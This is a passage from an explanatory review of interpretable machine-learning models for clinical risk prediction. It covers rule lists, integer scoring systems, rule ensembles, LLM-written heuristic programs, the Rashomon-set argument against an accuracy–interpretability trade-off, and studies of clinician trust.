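The comparison somewhat favours the new lists, because they were learned from the same database as the test patients, with the same coding habits, while CHADS2 was developed elsewhere. Among the 4,218 men, the new lists scored 0.738 and CHADS2 scored 0.730, a difference far smaller than the variation between rounds of testing. Among the 8,368 women, the scores were 0.747 and 0.717. The result is good evidence that an algorithm can produce a list as short as CHADS2 that ranks Medicaid patients better, but weaker evidence that doctors elsewhere should switch.

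CHADS2's stated risks are least certain for the patients in most danger, a weakness that the AUC doesn't measure. According to the earlier version of the paper, those risks came from 1,733 patients who had 94 strokes among them, and only five of the patients had the top score of 6. The list's risks come from far more strokes. But some of its patients presumably took blood thinners, so the list gives the risk under whatever treatment people were getting, much as the asthma rule did.

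This list is one of several good ones. The five rounds of cross-validation produced five lists that overlapped a lot but differed in places. Letham and colleagues accept that most problems have many models of about equal quality, and they regard this as an advantage because doctors can choose among them. Having many good models also means that the absence of diabetes from one list is not evidence that diabetes is unimportant.

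### Proving that no better list exists

A random search can find a very good list but cannot establish that there is no better one. CORELS, which Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2017, can. The name is short for "certifiably optimal rule lists". It gives each list a score, and this time the lowest score wins:

score = error + λ × number of rules

The error is the share of training patients whom the list misclassifies, and the closing "otherwise" does not count as a rule. λ (lambda) is the price of one more rule. Suppose one list has two rules and 20% error, and another has five rules and 18% error:

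| | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules, 20% error | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Five rules, 18% error | 0.23 | 0.205 |

The short list scores better when λ, the penalty for each rule, is above about 0.0067, and the long list scores better below that. With 1,000 patients and λ = 0.01, each extra rule has to prevent more than ten errors to be worth including. Someone has to decide how many extra errors to accept for a simpler list, because this can't be calculated from the records.

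CORELS builds rule lists from the top down and uses bounds to avoid building most of them. A rule list stops at the first match, so later rules can't correct errors made by the opening rules. No list can therefore score lower than the error rate of its opening rules plus the penalty for those rules. If the best list found so far scores 0.22, and a new one opens with a rule that covers 500 of the 1,000 patients and misclassifies 215 of them, every list with that opening scores at least 0.215 + 0.01 = 0.225, and CORELS can discard them all. With 100 candidate rules and a limit of five per list, this eliminates more than 90 million lists.

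The same arithmetic gives other bounds. At λ = 0.01, a list of 22 rules scores at least 0.22 even if it makes no errors, so the search can skip lists of that length or longer. A rule that covers fewer than ten patients cannot prevent ten errors, so the search can skip it too. When two lists start with the same rules in a different order, CORELS keeps only the opening with fewer errors, because both openings leave the same patients for the later rules.

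Once the algorithm has checked or discarded every possible list, the best one it found is guaranteed to be optimal, but only for the given records, candidates and λ. If the candidates include "over 60" and "over 70" but not "over 65", CORELS cannot place the cutoff at 65, even if the risk changes there. An optimal list can also fit quirks of its training patients, so, like any other model, it needs testing on new patients.

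Minimising errors is also a poor goal when the illness is rare. In the stroke list, only the first group has a risk above 50%, so a list that minimised errors would classify nearly everyone as "no stroke", including patients with a 48% risk. Users can avoid this by weighting a missed stroke more heavily than a false alarm, but then they also have to choose the weight.

### Scores with whole-number points

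Scoring systems have a problem similar to that of greedy trees, because people usually build them in stages. They fit a formula and then round its weights. Rounding did little harm to the nausea formula, but it can do a lot. Suppose four findings each have a weight of 0.4 and the formula starts from −1. A patient with all four has a total of 0.6 and a risk of 65%. Rounding each weight down to 0 leaves the patient with no points and a risk of 27%.

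RiskSLIM, by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, searches for whole-number points directly. It minimises

average loss + C × number of findings that get points

where C works like λ in CORELS, as the price of including one more finding. The loss depends on the predicted risk, not just on whether the final classification is right. For a patient who turns out to be ill, it is −ln(predicted risk), so a prediction of 90% costs 0.11 and a prediction of 10% costs 2.30. Because confident mistakes are so expensive, the search favours points whose totals give realistic risks. In the example above, it could give one point to two of the four findings and none to the others. The patient's risk would then be 73%, which is much closer to 65%.

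With ten findings, each given a whole number of points from −5 to 5, there are about 26 billion possible scores. RiskSLIM replaces the curved loss function with straight lines that lie below it, so that standard software can solve the problem. It then adds lines where the fit is poor and solves the problem again. Because the lines never rise above the true loss, each solution gives a lower limit on the loss any score can achieve. When the loss of the best score found equals that limit, no other score can do better.

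Users can also add their own requirements, such as "no more than five findings" or "asthma must not lower the risk". The Pittsburgh team could have used the second requirement, but they would first have had to notice the asthma problem.

When a score's points are chosen by judgement, a higher score can have a lower estimated risk. Letham and colleagues cite a study of CHA2DS2-VASc in which the estimated risk of stroke was 9.6% for patients with 7 points but 6.7% for those with 8. They think this is a sign that simply adding up these factors is a poor model of stroke. But the difference could be due to chance if as few patients had those scores as had the top CHADS2 scores.

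### Rules without an order

Later lines in a rule list are easy to misread because each applies only to patients who fit none of the lines above it. Line 6 of the stroke list gives a 4.6% risk for people aged 70 or under who fit none of the first five lines, not for everyone in that age group. In a list of thirty rules, the last would come with 29 such exceptions.

Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, tried to avoid this with unordered rules that each give a probability. They wanted to predict which patients would have to return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it for an ordinary ward. Their data covered 12,172 admissions to one Dutch university hospital between 2011 and 2020, and 852 of these (7%) led to a return. The researchers summarised each admission in 550 facts, learned the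 rules from 9,737 randomly chosen admissions, and tested them on the other 2,435. They ended up with five rules:

| Patients | Risk of return | Number in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Highest urea at least 12.1, and median breathing rate at least 23.5 in the last 24 hours | 22.3% | 494 |
| Slow clotting (APTT at least 43.1), and average urea at least 16.3 | 19.9% | 548 |
| Average white-cell count at least 20.8 in the last 24 hours | 16.2% | 464 |
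| Six or more potassium tests in the first 24 hours, and not there after heart or chest surgery | 13.1% | 1,979 |
| Two or more platelet counts in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and there after heart or chest surgery | 1.9% | 3,922 |
| None of these | 5.9% | 3,220 |

The groups overlap, since their sizes add up to 890 more than the number of training admissions. When a patient fits two rules, the model pools everyone who fits either rule and uses the share who returned as the predicted risk. The first rule covers 494 admissions with 110 returns, and the second covers 548 with 109 returns. The paper does not give the overlap, but suppose 150 admissions fit both rules and 36 of those led to a return. The pooled risk is then (110 + 109 − 36) / (494 + 548 − 150), or 20.5%.

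The estimated risk for a patient with both warning signs is lower than the 22.3% for the first rule alone, and lower than the 24% among patients who actually had both. The learning method limits such errors by favouring rule sets in which overlapping groups have similar risks. This lets a doctor read the risk from each rule without checking the others.

The five rules had an AUC of 0.705 on the test admissions. CART reached 0.686 with 27 rules. The intervals around these two figures overlap heavily, so the five rules are simpler but not clearly more accurate. CN2, an older rule learner, reached 0.647 with 846 rules. XGBoost, a black-box model made up of many trees, reached 0.752.

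Two of the five rules describe what the staff did as well as the patient's condition. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so a count of six potassium tests partly reflects their judgement. The rule would probably stop working if the hospital changed its testing routine. Rules like this are also easy to misread. Yang and colleagues themselves describe the last group as having a *low* number of platelet counts, although the rule requires at least two.

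The records also lacked do-not-resuscitate orders. Some very ill patients will not have returned to the hospital because they had agreed not to, so they appear in the data as successful discharges. This is similar to the asthma problem, but reading the five rules would not reveal it.

### Adding what doctors know

All these methods learn from outcomes alone, apart from requirements that users add by hand. Researchers can bring in medical knowledge more systematically by asking clinicians to judge the rules that an algorithm has found, or by having a language model write the rules.

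Digitale and colleagues took the first approach in their study of children on ventilators. They used RuleFit, an algorithm that grows many small trees and turns the paths through them into rules. It then gives each rule a weight, using a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. It produced 96 rules from the training records and kept 46, which the clinicians later reviewed. The prediction is a weighted sum of all the rules that fit the child, so even after the review, a doctor could not work it out at the bedside.

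To decide which rules to drop, the researchers ranked all 46 twice, once by how often the children in each group came off the ventilator successfully and once by the clinicians' opinion. They then scored each rule by dividing the difference between its two ranks by the spread of the clinicians' answers. One rule ranked 30th in the data and 4th among the clinicians, and another ranked 17th and 32nd. Their scores were almost the same, 37.7 and 36.7, because the clinicians agreed more closely about the second rule.

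Most of the clinicians thought the second rule made no difference either way, but the formula mistakenly treats this as agreement that the rule was wrong. The best-performing version dropped that rule and two others. Digitale and colleagues also tried a version that kept every rule but reduced the weights of the disputed ones. At the second unit, it did almost as well as the version that dropped three rules, with an AUC of 0.796.

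In the second approach, described in *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a rule-based model as a short computer program and then improves it. It starts with two tables. The first contains statistics from the training data, such as each finding's average and how strongly it is associated with the illness. The language model produces the second itself, from the names of the findings and a description of the task. For each finding, this second table lists the expected effect, a medical reason, a suggested cut-off and the language model's confidence.

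The language model uses these tables to write a first program, either a series of if-then branches or a points score, with a comment explaining each branch. The system runs the program on the training patients and gives the language model a sample of those the program got wrong. After an edit, it also gives a sample of those that the previous version got right and the new one gets wrong. The language model then makes a small edit, such as moving a cut-off, and the cycle repeats. An edit does not have to improve the program. At the end, the system picks the version that did best on a separate set of validation patients. According to one passage in the paper, validation feedback drives the edits, but according to the method section, the language model receives only training errors. The finished program runs without a language model.

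In one example using records of critically ill patients, the first version correctly identified 95% of the positive cases but only 15% of the negative ones. The system selected the version produced after nine rounds of edits, whose accuracy was much better balanced between positive and negative cases.

The medical knowledge helped most when there was little data. With ten training patients from the same database, programs that used both tables were right 64% of the time, compared with 57% for programs that used only the statistics. With 3,000 patients, both were right 71% of the time. This is consistent with the language model's general knowledge making up for missing patient data. With ten patients, the method also beat all ten other methods that Xu and colleagues tried, the best of which was right 58% of the time.

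Their broader claims are less convincing. They report that the method beat CORELS at every training set size, both on this database and on a second task, predicting depression from blood chemistry. But they measured this with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and ignores how many well patients a model correctly identifies. Half of the test patients were ill, so a program that called everyone ill would have an F1 of 0.667. On the depression task, the method always scored lower than that, between 0.587 and 0.623, and classified only 53% to 58% of patients correctly. CORELS had higher accuracy on both tasks whenever there were 100 or more training patients.

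The results for CORELS also look doubtful. When five in six of the training patients had depression, it classified nobody as depressed. Its objective favors rules that make fewer training errors, and classifying everybody as depressed would have made far fewer, so the researchers may have run it incorrectly.

A program like this is easy to update, at least in principle. Xu and colleagues simulated a hospital that stops recording one set of signs of sepsis and starts recording another, with only 40 patients under the new system. Revising the old program gave an F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.665 for starting again, but both were correct 59% of the time, and the revised program differed mostly in classifying more patients as ill.

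Reviewers should also be careful with the medical reasons given in the code's comments. The software checks that each program has valid syntax and loads properly, but not that these reasons are true. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any cut-off, which could make a misleading rule harder to spot than one with no explanation. Hospitals must also consider privacy, because the samples of errors are patients' records, and a hospital would be sending them to an outside company if that company runs the language model.

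### When rules stop being readable

All the models so far consist of rules, but they vary enormously in length. A doctor can use the seven-line stroke list directly. Clinicians could work through the 46 ventilator rules once, but not for every patient. *Federated Rule Ensemble Method in Medical Data* (Wan, Tanioka and Shimokawa, 2026) provides an example of what happens with even longer models.

An adapted version of RuleFit lets several hospitals build one model without sharing patients' records. Each hospital first counts how many of its patients fall into each range of age and other measurements, and adds random noise to the counts to protect individuals. A central server combines the counts and sends back a common set of cut-offs. Without common cut-offs, one hospital might split patients at age 57 and another at 58, and the combined model would contain many near-duplicate rules. The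 hospitals then grow decision trees on their own data and send the resulting rules to the server. Finally, they calculate the rules' weights together, exchanging only intermediate results.

The researchers applied this to 371 trauma patients from three hospitals, to predict who would die. There were only four facts about each patient: age, sex, a score for the severity of the injuries (from 1 to 75) and a score for consciousness (from 3 to 15). The model had 82 rules. These are the five that Wan and colleagues list as the most important among those that cover more than a tenth of patients:

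| | Rule | Effect on the odds of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 57.23, consciousness at least 5.086, injury score under 57.66 | × 0.80 |
| 2 | At least 22.27 years old, injury score at least 26.73 | × 1.21 |
| 3 | Under 56.64, injury score under 57.66 | × 0.82 |
| 4 | Under 57.23, injury score under 57.66 | × 0.82 |
| 5 | Under 33.4, consciousness at least 3.703, injury score under 57.66 | × 0.84 |

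Each of these rules is readable on its own, but together they are hard to interpret. Rules 3 and 4 differ only for patients aged between 56.64 and 57.23, despite the shared cut-offs, and rule 1 is rule 4 with an extra condition. A 30-year-old with an injury score of 20 and a consciousness score of 14 fits rules 1, 3, 4 and 5, which multiply the odds of death by 0.80 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.84, or 0.45. This is not the model's estimate of the effect of being young, because another 77 rules may raise or lower it, so a doctor would need a computer to find that effect.

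So the number of facts a model uses is a poor guide to whether anyone can follow it. The nausea score also uses four facts, and a patient could check her own score.

Sirocchi and Verda (2025) note in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs* that rule-based models in medicine can grow to hundreds of rules, at which point users can no longer tell which findings matter or which ones work together. They address this by drawing the model as a graph. Each finding is a dot, and a line between two dots shows how much the pair contributes to the same rules.

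To calculate the strength of a line, they first rate each rule by the share of patients in the right class whom it covers, multiplied by one minus the share in other classes whom it covers by mistake. A rule that covers 60% of the patients who died and 10% of those who survived gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. They then rate each finding in the rule by how much the rule's errors increase without it. If age gets 0.5 and injury severity gets 0.4, this rule's contribution to the line between them is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.108. Suppose a second, weaker rule contributes 0.017. The strength of the line is

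1 − (1 − 0.108) × (1 − 0.017) = 0.123

before a final step that scales all the values in the graph to add up to 100. Because the contributions combine in this way, one rule in which two findings matter a great deal can produce a strong line, even if they rarely appear together elsewhere. A finding can also have a line to itself, which keeps rules with a single condition from disappearing.

Such a graph could help a researcher compare two large models or notice that a model relies on an unexpected pair of findings. But it is a summary made after the fact, like the explanations of black boxes that Rudin criticises, and it omits the cut-offs and the direction of each effect. A doctor who sees a thick line between age and injury severity cannot tell whether the model puts a 57-year-old at higher risk than a 56-year-old, or by how much.

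## Does a short rule predict worse than a complex model?

One disputed claim is that readable models are generally less accurate, so doctors who want a model they can follow have to accept more wrong predictions. The opposing claim is that a good readable model predicts about as well as any black box when the records contain a modest number of meaningful findings, such as ages, diagnoses and blood tests.

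Much of the evidence concerns logistic regression, which is easier to follow than a neural network but often far longer than a bedside rule. Even if a regression that uses sixty findings predicts as well as a neural network, a rule with four conditions may predict worse than both.

### How the trade-off came into dispute

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complex models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. She replies that he was grading CART, his own greedy program, and that there may have been better trees that CART could not find.

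Some health researchers designed their systems on the assumption that accuracy and interpretability conflict. *Using Computational Approaches to Improve Risk-Stratified Patient Management* (2015) calls them "frequently 2 conflicting goals" and proposes running two models side by side. The most accurate model would make the predictions, and a separate set of rules mined from past records would give doctors reasons for them. But because the rules would not come from the first model, the reasons might have nothing to do with how it made its predictions.

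Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the 137 at high risk of bias, machine learning had a higher AUC on average, by about the difference between 0.75 and 0.81.

Later studies have produced similar results. *Temporal Generalizability of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium* (2023) includes an analysis of patients who had emergency surgery. A logistic regression with five variables, including age, blood loss and time under anaesthetic, ranked these patients by risk of delirium about as well as XGBoost, and its predicted risks were better calibrated.

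### Trying every short rule

EXPLORE, an algorithm from Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, allows a more direct test of short rules. It learns a single yes-or-no rule whose conditions are joined by "and" and "or", such as "flag the patient if she is over 70 and has diabetes, or if she has had a stroke". Rijnbeek and Kors (2010), in *Finding a short and accurate decision rule in disjunctive normal form*, describe the search:

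1. The user chooses a measure to maximise and sets minimum values for others. For a life-threatening disease, that might be the highest possible sensitivity with a specificity of at least 95%.
2. The program sets aside a third of the training patients. On the rest, it tries every rule with one condition and keeps the best one that meets the minimum.
3. It does the same for two conditions, then three, and stops when a longer rule no longer does better on the patients it set aside.
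4. It goes back to all the training patients and finds the best rule of the chosen length.

The program can try every rule only because it can safely discard many of them. Suppose three ill patients have test results of 5.1, 5.2 and 6.0, and three well patients have results of 4.5, 5.0 and 5.4. The rule "above 5.05" flags all three ill patients and one well patient. The program can then discard "above 4.75", which flags the same ill patients but two well ones, and "above 5.15" and "above 5.3", which flag the same well patient but fewer ill ones. The only other cut-off worth trying is "above 5.7", which flags one ill patient and no well ones.

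Requiring a minimum specificity shortens the search further, because the program can skip every "or" rule containing an alternative that already flags too many healthy patients. On a set of 270 heart patients, searching all rules with four conditions took 1.3 hours when the goal was accuracy, but about 3.5 minutes when the goal was sensitivity with a specificity of at least 95%.

EXPLORE searches every rule of each length it tries, but it can stop as soon as adding a condition brings no improvement. In the invented transplant example, where the body rejects the organ if exactly one of donor and recipient has a marker, the perfect rule needs four conditions. The best rules with two and three conditions are both right for 75% of patients, so EXPLORE could stop before trying four.

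Rijnbeek and Kors compared EXPLORE with eight other rule learners on twelve small public datasets, seven of them medical. On average, its rules were right 86.9% of the time and had 3.6 conditions. The other programs averaged between 81.8% and 86.0%, with between 5.5 and 1,920 conditions. So short rules can match much longer ones, but the comparison included no black-box models.

A later paper, also called *EXPLORE*, does include them. It compared an updated version of the algorithm with seven others on five prediction tasks, using Dutch general practice records. Random forests, XGBoost and LASSO (a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful findings to zero) consistently had the highest AUCs. Decision trees and EXPLORE came next. RIPPER (which learns rules greedily), GOSDT-G (which searches for optimal small trees) and IHT (which limits a regression to a few findings) did worse.

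EXPLORE's rules used at most five findings, far fewer than the leading models did. The researchers conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability varies in strength by task.

This result counts against the idea that a very short rule is usually as good as a complex model. It is weaker evidence for black boxes, because LASSO was among the best performers and its predictions are weighted sums, like the nausea formula. Much of the loss in performance seems to come from cutting a model down to five findings, not from giving up forests of trees. Some of it may also come from the measure, since a single yes-or-no rule gives all flagged patients the same score, which tends to lower its AUC.

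### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

Rudin's case against the trade-off rests on the Rashomon set, the collection of models that predict almost equally well. Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it for a given class of models and a given set of training patients. A model f belongs to the set if

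loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in the class + θ

where θ (theta) is the amount of extra error that the user will tolerate. If the best rule list misclassifies 18% of patients and θ is two percentage points, every list with an error of 20% or less is in the set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to it.

If many models predict nearly as well as the best one, some of them are probably simple. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best and 526 are simple. If the simple models were scattered through the class at random, the chance that at least one was nearly as good as the best would be over 99%. If only 0.1% of the models were that good, the class would need about 5,156 simple models to reach the same chance.

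Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random scattering is artificial, and they give a more realistic version with three conditions. Every complex model must have a simple model close to it, a small change in a model must change its loss only slightly, and the Rashomon set must be large enough to contain a complex model and every model close to it. The set then contains a simple model too.

Rudin and her colleagues think medical records often meet these conditions because medical outcomes are noisy. If two patients have identical records but only one has a stroke, no model that uses those records can get both right. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), noise makes complex models do much worse on new patients than on the patients they learned from. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share perform nearly as well as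 the best one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that analysts have to simplify even when the process behind the data is complicated, because a complex model would fit the noise.

Images labelled "chair" or "no chair" have almost no such noise, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin uses this difference to explain why neural networks transformed image recognition but, in her view, "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. She had worked on one such problem, predicting which New York manholes would catch fire or explode. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could follow the regression, so their comments helped her team find faults in the data.

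### Where the argument can fail

A large Rashomon set does not help if the chosen type of simple model cannot represent the pattern in the data. For instance, a score that adds points for each marker cannot describe the transplant example. If either marker alone earns enough points to predict rejection, the two together earn even more, so the score wrongly predicts rejection for patients with both markers, who keep the organ. Thousands of complex models could fit the data perfectly without any points score coming close, although a list of two rules would also fit perfectly.

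The conditions are also hard to check. The theory depends on the set for future patients, which Semenova and colleagues say nobody can measure, and it offers no guarantee if that set is small. Noise also matters less as the number of patients grows, so a complex model that fails on 500 patients may pick up real patterns in 500,000.

"Simple" has a technical meaning in these proofs. In the example with 526 models, it means only that a model comes from a smaller class, and such a model may not be usable at a bedside. Rudin's own idea of a simple model extends beyond a rule with five conditions to anything that fits on a sheet of paper, such as a sum of separate risk curves like those in the 2015 pneumonia model. She points out that ordinary regression is often too simple for medicine because it forces the score to rise or fall in a straight line with age.

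The Rashomon set also depends on the class of models considered. *EXPLORE* found between 1,381 and 20,320 nearly optimal rules for each task, but they were nearly optimal only compared with the best short rule, which ranked behind XGBoost. The rules also varied greatly in how well they worked on new patients. With so many rules, doctors can choose one that, for example, includes age and sex or builds on the CHADS2 stroke score.

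When there are many good models for an illness, any one of them is a poor guide to its causes. *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care* (Markus, Kors and colleagues, 2024) reports that both the clinical findings a model uses and whether a given finding raises or lowers the risk are unstable.

Analysts can look for indirect signs of a large set by running several very different algorithms, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends. If the algorithms perform about equally well, it is worth searching for a simple model that does too. The search may take several attempts. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven readable methods on 79 yes-or-no prediction problems and found no consistent winner and no reliable way to predict the winner from the characteristics of the data. If one readable model does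 badly, that is therefore only weak evidence that all of them would.

### Recent comparisons

Black-box models have improved since 2019. Besides boosted trees such as XGBoost, they now include tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on a wide variety of tables. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that one of them, TabPFN, takes a hospital's existing records as input and predicts a new patient's outcome without further training. This could be most useful when a hospital has few patients with known outcomes.

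*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares TabPFN with logistic regression on nine clinical tasks. On eight, their AUCs differed by at most 0.016, and regression was slightly ahead on two of those. On the ninth, a kidney dataset, TabPFN had a much higher AUC.

Two other studies from 2026 compared regression with XGBoost, giving both methods the same findings. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for hypoxic hepatitis* is about liver damage after heart bypass surgery. *Interpretable machine-learning prediction of severe myelosuppression in colorectal cancer patients receiving chemotherapy* is about a dangerous drop in blood cell production. The table gives AUCs for the models in these studies, the stroke list and the five intensive-care rules.

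| Prediction | Simpler model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Rule list, 0.756 | Average of many lists, 0.775 |
| Return to intensive care | Five rules, 0.705 | XGBoost, 0.752 |
| Liver damage after bypass surgery | Regression, 0.904 | XGBoost, 0.933 |
| Blood-cell production during chemotherapy | Regression, 0.809; decision tree, 0.839 | XGBoost, 0.906 |
| COVID-19 dataset | Regression, 0.727 | TabPFN, 0.743 |
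| Kidney dataset | Regression, 0.688 | TabPFN, 0.818 |

The complex model predicts better in every row, but the gaps range from 0.016 to 0.130 and some are uncertain. The liver study had only 626 patients and three findings, and each model's AUC varied between rounds of testing by more than the gap between the models. A random forest in that study had a perfect AUC of 1.000 on the patients it was trained on but 0.911 in cross-validation, which is the overfitting we would expect from Rudin's argument. The researchers declined to treat their results as evidence that machine learning was better.

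The gaps for chemotherapy and the kidney dataset are too large to dismiss, but they may overstate how much worse readable models predict, because regression is only one kind of readable model. In the chemotherapy study, the decision tree closed about a third of the gap between regression and XGBoost. Nobody tried an optimised rule list or a sum of risk curves on either task, so the true loss in predictive performance is unknown.

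The newest model is not always the most accurate. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on small diabetes (0.842 vs. 0.828) and heart (0.901 vs. 0.885) datasets, but lower on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.792 vs. 0.819 and 0.759 vs. 0.792).

Researchers sometimes choose the complex model even when they see little difference. *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* (2025) describes LASSO's performance as comparable to XGBoost's, but the team chose XGBoost, partly because it handles missing values and works with SHAP. On later patients, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.871 and a combination of several models had 0.888. The combination's AUC had been 0.952 on the earlier patients, so it fell by 0.064, far more than the 0.017 difference between the combination and XGBoost.

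### Where complex models win

Complex models have their clearest advantage with images, free text and waveforms such as heart tracings. Low noise in these problems is only part of the reason. Predicting from a chest X-ray whether a patient will die within five years is very noisy, but no short rule about pixels comes close to a good complex model.

A complex model can sometimes use data that are easier to collect. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Prediction of Heart Failure Risk* points out that the usual heart-failure scores require a full clinical evaluation, whereas portable devices can record a simple heart tracing almost anywhere. AI can find signs of hidden heart disease in such a tracing, including a weakly pumping heart that has not yet caused symptoms. A rule could use the AI's result as a condition, but the doctor could follow only the rule, not how the AI read the tracing.

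Complex models can also predict better on tables with thousands of columns, but do not always. *RAD-TFM* (2026) compares models that identify the source of tissue samples from the activity of their genes. For picking out samples from the omentum, a fatty sheet in the abdomen, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.711, XGBoost 0.975 and TabPFN 0.986. For telling colon from uterus, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.967 and TabPFN 0.962.

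Giving models long medical histories has had mixed results. *Outcome-specific value of longitudinal clinical information and model complexity for dynamic prediction* (2026) compares LightGBM, another boosted-tree model, with a penalised regression in people with type 2 diabetes. For fatty liver disease, LightGBM had a fairly consistent advantage when the models included patients' histories. For coronary disease, its AUC was 0.024 higher using current findings, but the size of the difference changed when the researchers varied the analysis. The two models were about equal for high blood pressure, and regression did as well or better on some measures for kidney and eye disease. A short rule can also use a history if someone first reduces it to a finding, such as "blood sugar has risen since last year".

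### What a difference in AUC means for a decision

The AUC covers every threshold, but a doctor usually acts at one, so the same gain in AUC can matter a great deal or not at all. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and doctors treat only the high-risk group. Each cell gives the number of ill patients, then the number of well ones.

| Risk group | Old model | Model A | Model B |
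|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 / 90 | 60 / 90 | 65 / 90 |
| Medium | 30 / 310 | 30 / 310 | 25 / 310 |
| Low | 10 / 500 | 8 / 200 | 10 / 500 |
| Very low | none | 2 / 300 | none |
| AUC | 0.816 | 0.827 | 0.827 |

Both new models raise the AUC by 0.011. Model A only subdivides patients whom nobody was going to treat, so it changes no decisions. Model B finds five more ill patients with no additional false alarms. If the decision were whom to send home without tests, model A would be the useful one, because only 0.7% of its very-low-risk group are ill, compared with 2% of the old model's low-risk group.

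In the chemotherapy study, for example, XGBoost and the random forest had almost identical AUCs (0.906 and 0.905) but differed in their errors. The published figures imply that about 30% of patients had the complication, so for every 1,000 patients, XGBoost would miss about 41 cases and raise 111 false alarms, while the random forest would miss 85 and raise 41. The researchers preferred XGBoost, noting its higher sensitivity, but they could have made the forest more sensitive by lowering its threshold, which would also have raised more false alarms. The better balance depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which a measure called net benefit takes into account.

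At the thresholds the researchers used, the decision tree and XGBoost would make the same number of errors, even though the tree's AUC was 0.067 lower. Per 1,000 patients, the tree would miss about 61 cases and raise 91 false alarms, which is 20 more missed cases and 20 fewer false alarms than XGBoost. XGBoost is still the better choice at these thresholds if missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, as it probably is when the complication is dangerous.

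## Do clinicians trust readable models more, and decide better with them?

Defenders of readable models expect clinicians to use them better than they use black boxes, which could make up for a small loss of accuracy. To test this, researchers have to measure what clinicians do with a model as well as what they think of it.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Stated trust is how much clinicians say they trust a model, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Reliance is how they use the model in their decisions, such as how often they follow its advice. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

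Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no answer for each of 100 patients and is correct for 80. A doctor who overrules it for exactly the 20 patients it gets wrong is correct for all 100. If she instead overrules it for 20 patients picked at random, she is correct for only 68 on average, because most of the answers she rejects are correct. A doctor who follows the model for 80 of the 100 patients can therefore do better or worse than the model, depending on which answers she overrules.

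Clinicians' stated trust can be a poor guide to whether a prediction deserves trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians rated their trust in an AI's diagnoses of skin images, first without explanations and then with them. Explanations raised the average rating by 17.5%. But ratings were much higher when the clinician agreed with the diagnosis (an average of 7.55) than when they disagreed (4.80). When the explanations also showed the AI's confidence level, trust was almost the same for high-confidence diagnoses (6.95) as for low-confidence ones (6.96).

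### What clinicians ask for

The VOCAL-Penn score estimates how likely a patient with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) is to die after surgery, or to become seriously ill as the liver fails. Doctors enter nine facts into a web calculator, which has more than 15,000 users a year. Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025), in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, interviewed 22 clinicians about it for roughly half an hour each. Five features came up repeatedly:

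- Efficiency: few inputs, no units to convert, and a result in under a minute.
- Accessibility: a place in the hospital's record system or on a website that doctors already use, and a version that works on a phone.
- Transparency: a clear account of how researchers developed and tested the score, and inputs with an obvious meaning. Some clinicians disliked the ASA class, an anaesthetist's grading of how ill a patient is, because two doctors may grade the same patient differently.
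- Accuracy: better predictions than existing scores give, confirmed by external validation, which means testing the unchanged score on patients elsewhere.
- Generalisability: evidence that the score works for patients like their own. The score came from the records of American veterans, few of whom are women.

Being able to follow the calculation is only part of one of these. One clinician felt they understood the score because it includes "the variables that I think would be relevant", which is a weaker kind of understanding than advocates of readable models have in mind. The pneumonia model would have passed the same check even though it got the direction of asthma's effect wrong, because doctors consider asthma relevant to pneumonia.

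Some of the clinicians found external validation more persuasive. One reported more confidence in the score after seeing that it had worked in other health systems, which is a sound reason to trust it.

The sample leans towards people who already liked VOCAL-Penn. Fifteen of the 22 were liver specialists, only two were surgeons, and nine used the score regularly. The interviewers work at the university it is named after, and they began by demonstrating it. Khan and colleagues also compare it with the Child–Turcotte–Pugh score, an older measure of liver disease that hospitals almost everywhere have built into their record systems. The older score relies partly on subjective judgements and ignores the type of operation, and they say VOCAL-Penn predicts deaths after surgery more accurately. The older score's popularity suggests that convenience and habit can matter more than accuracy.

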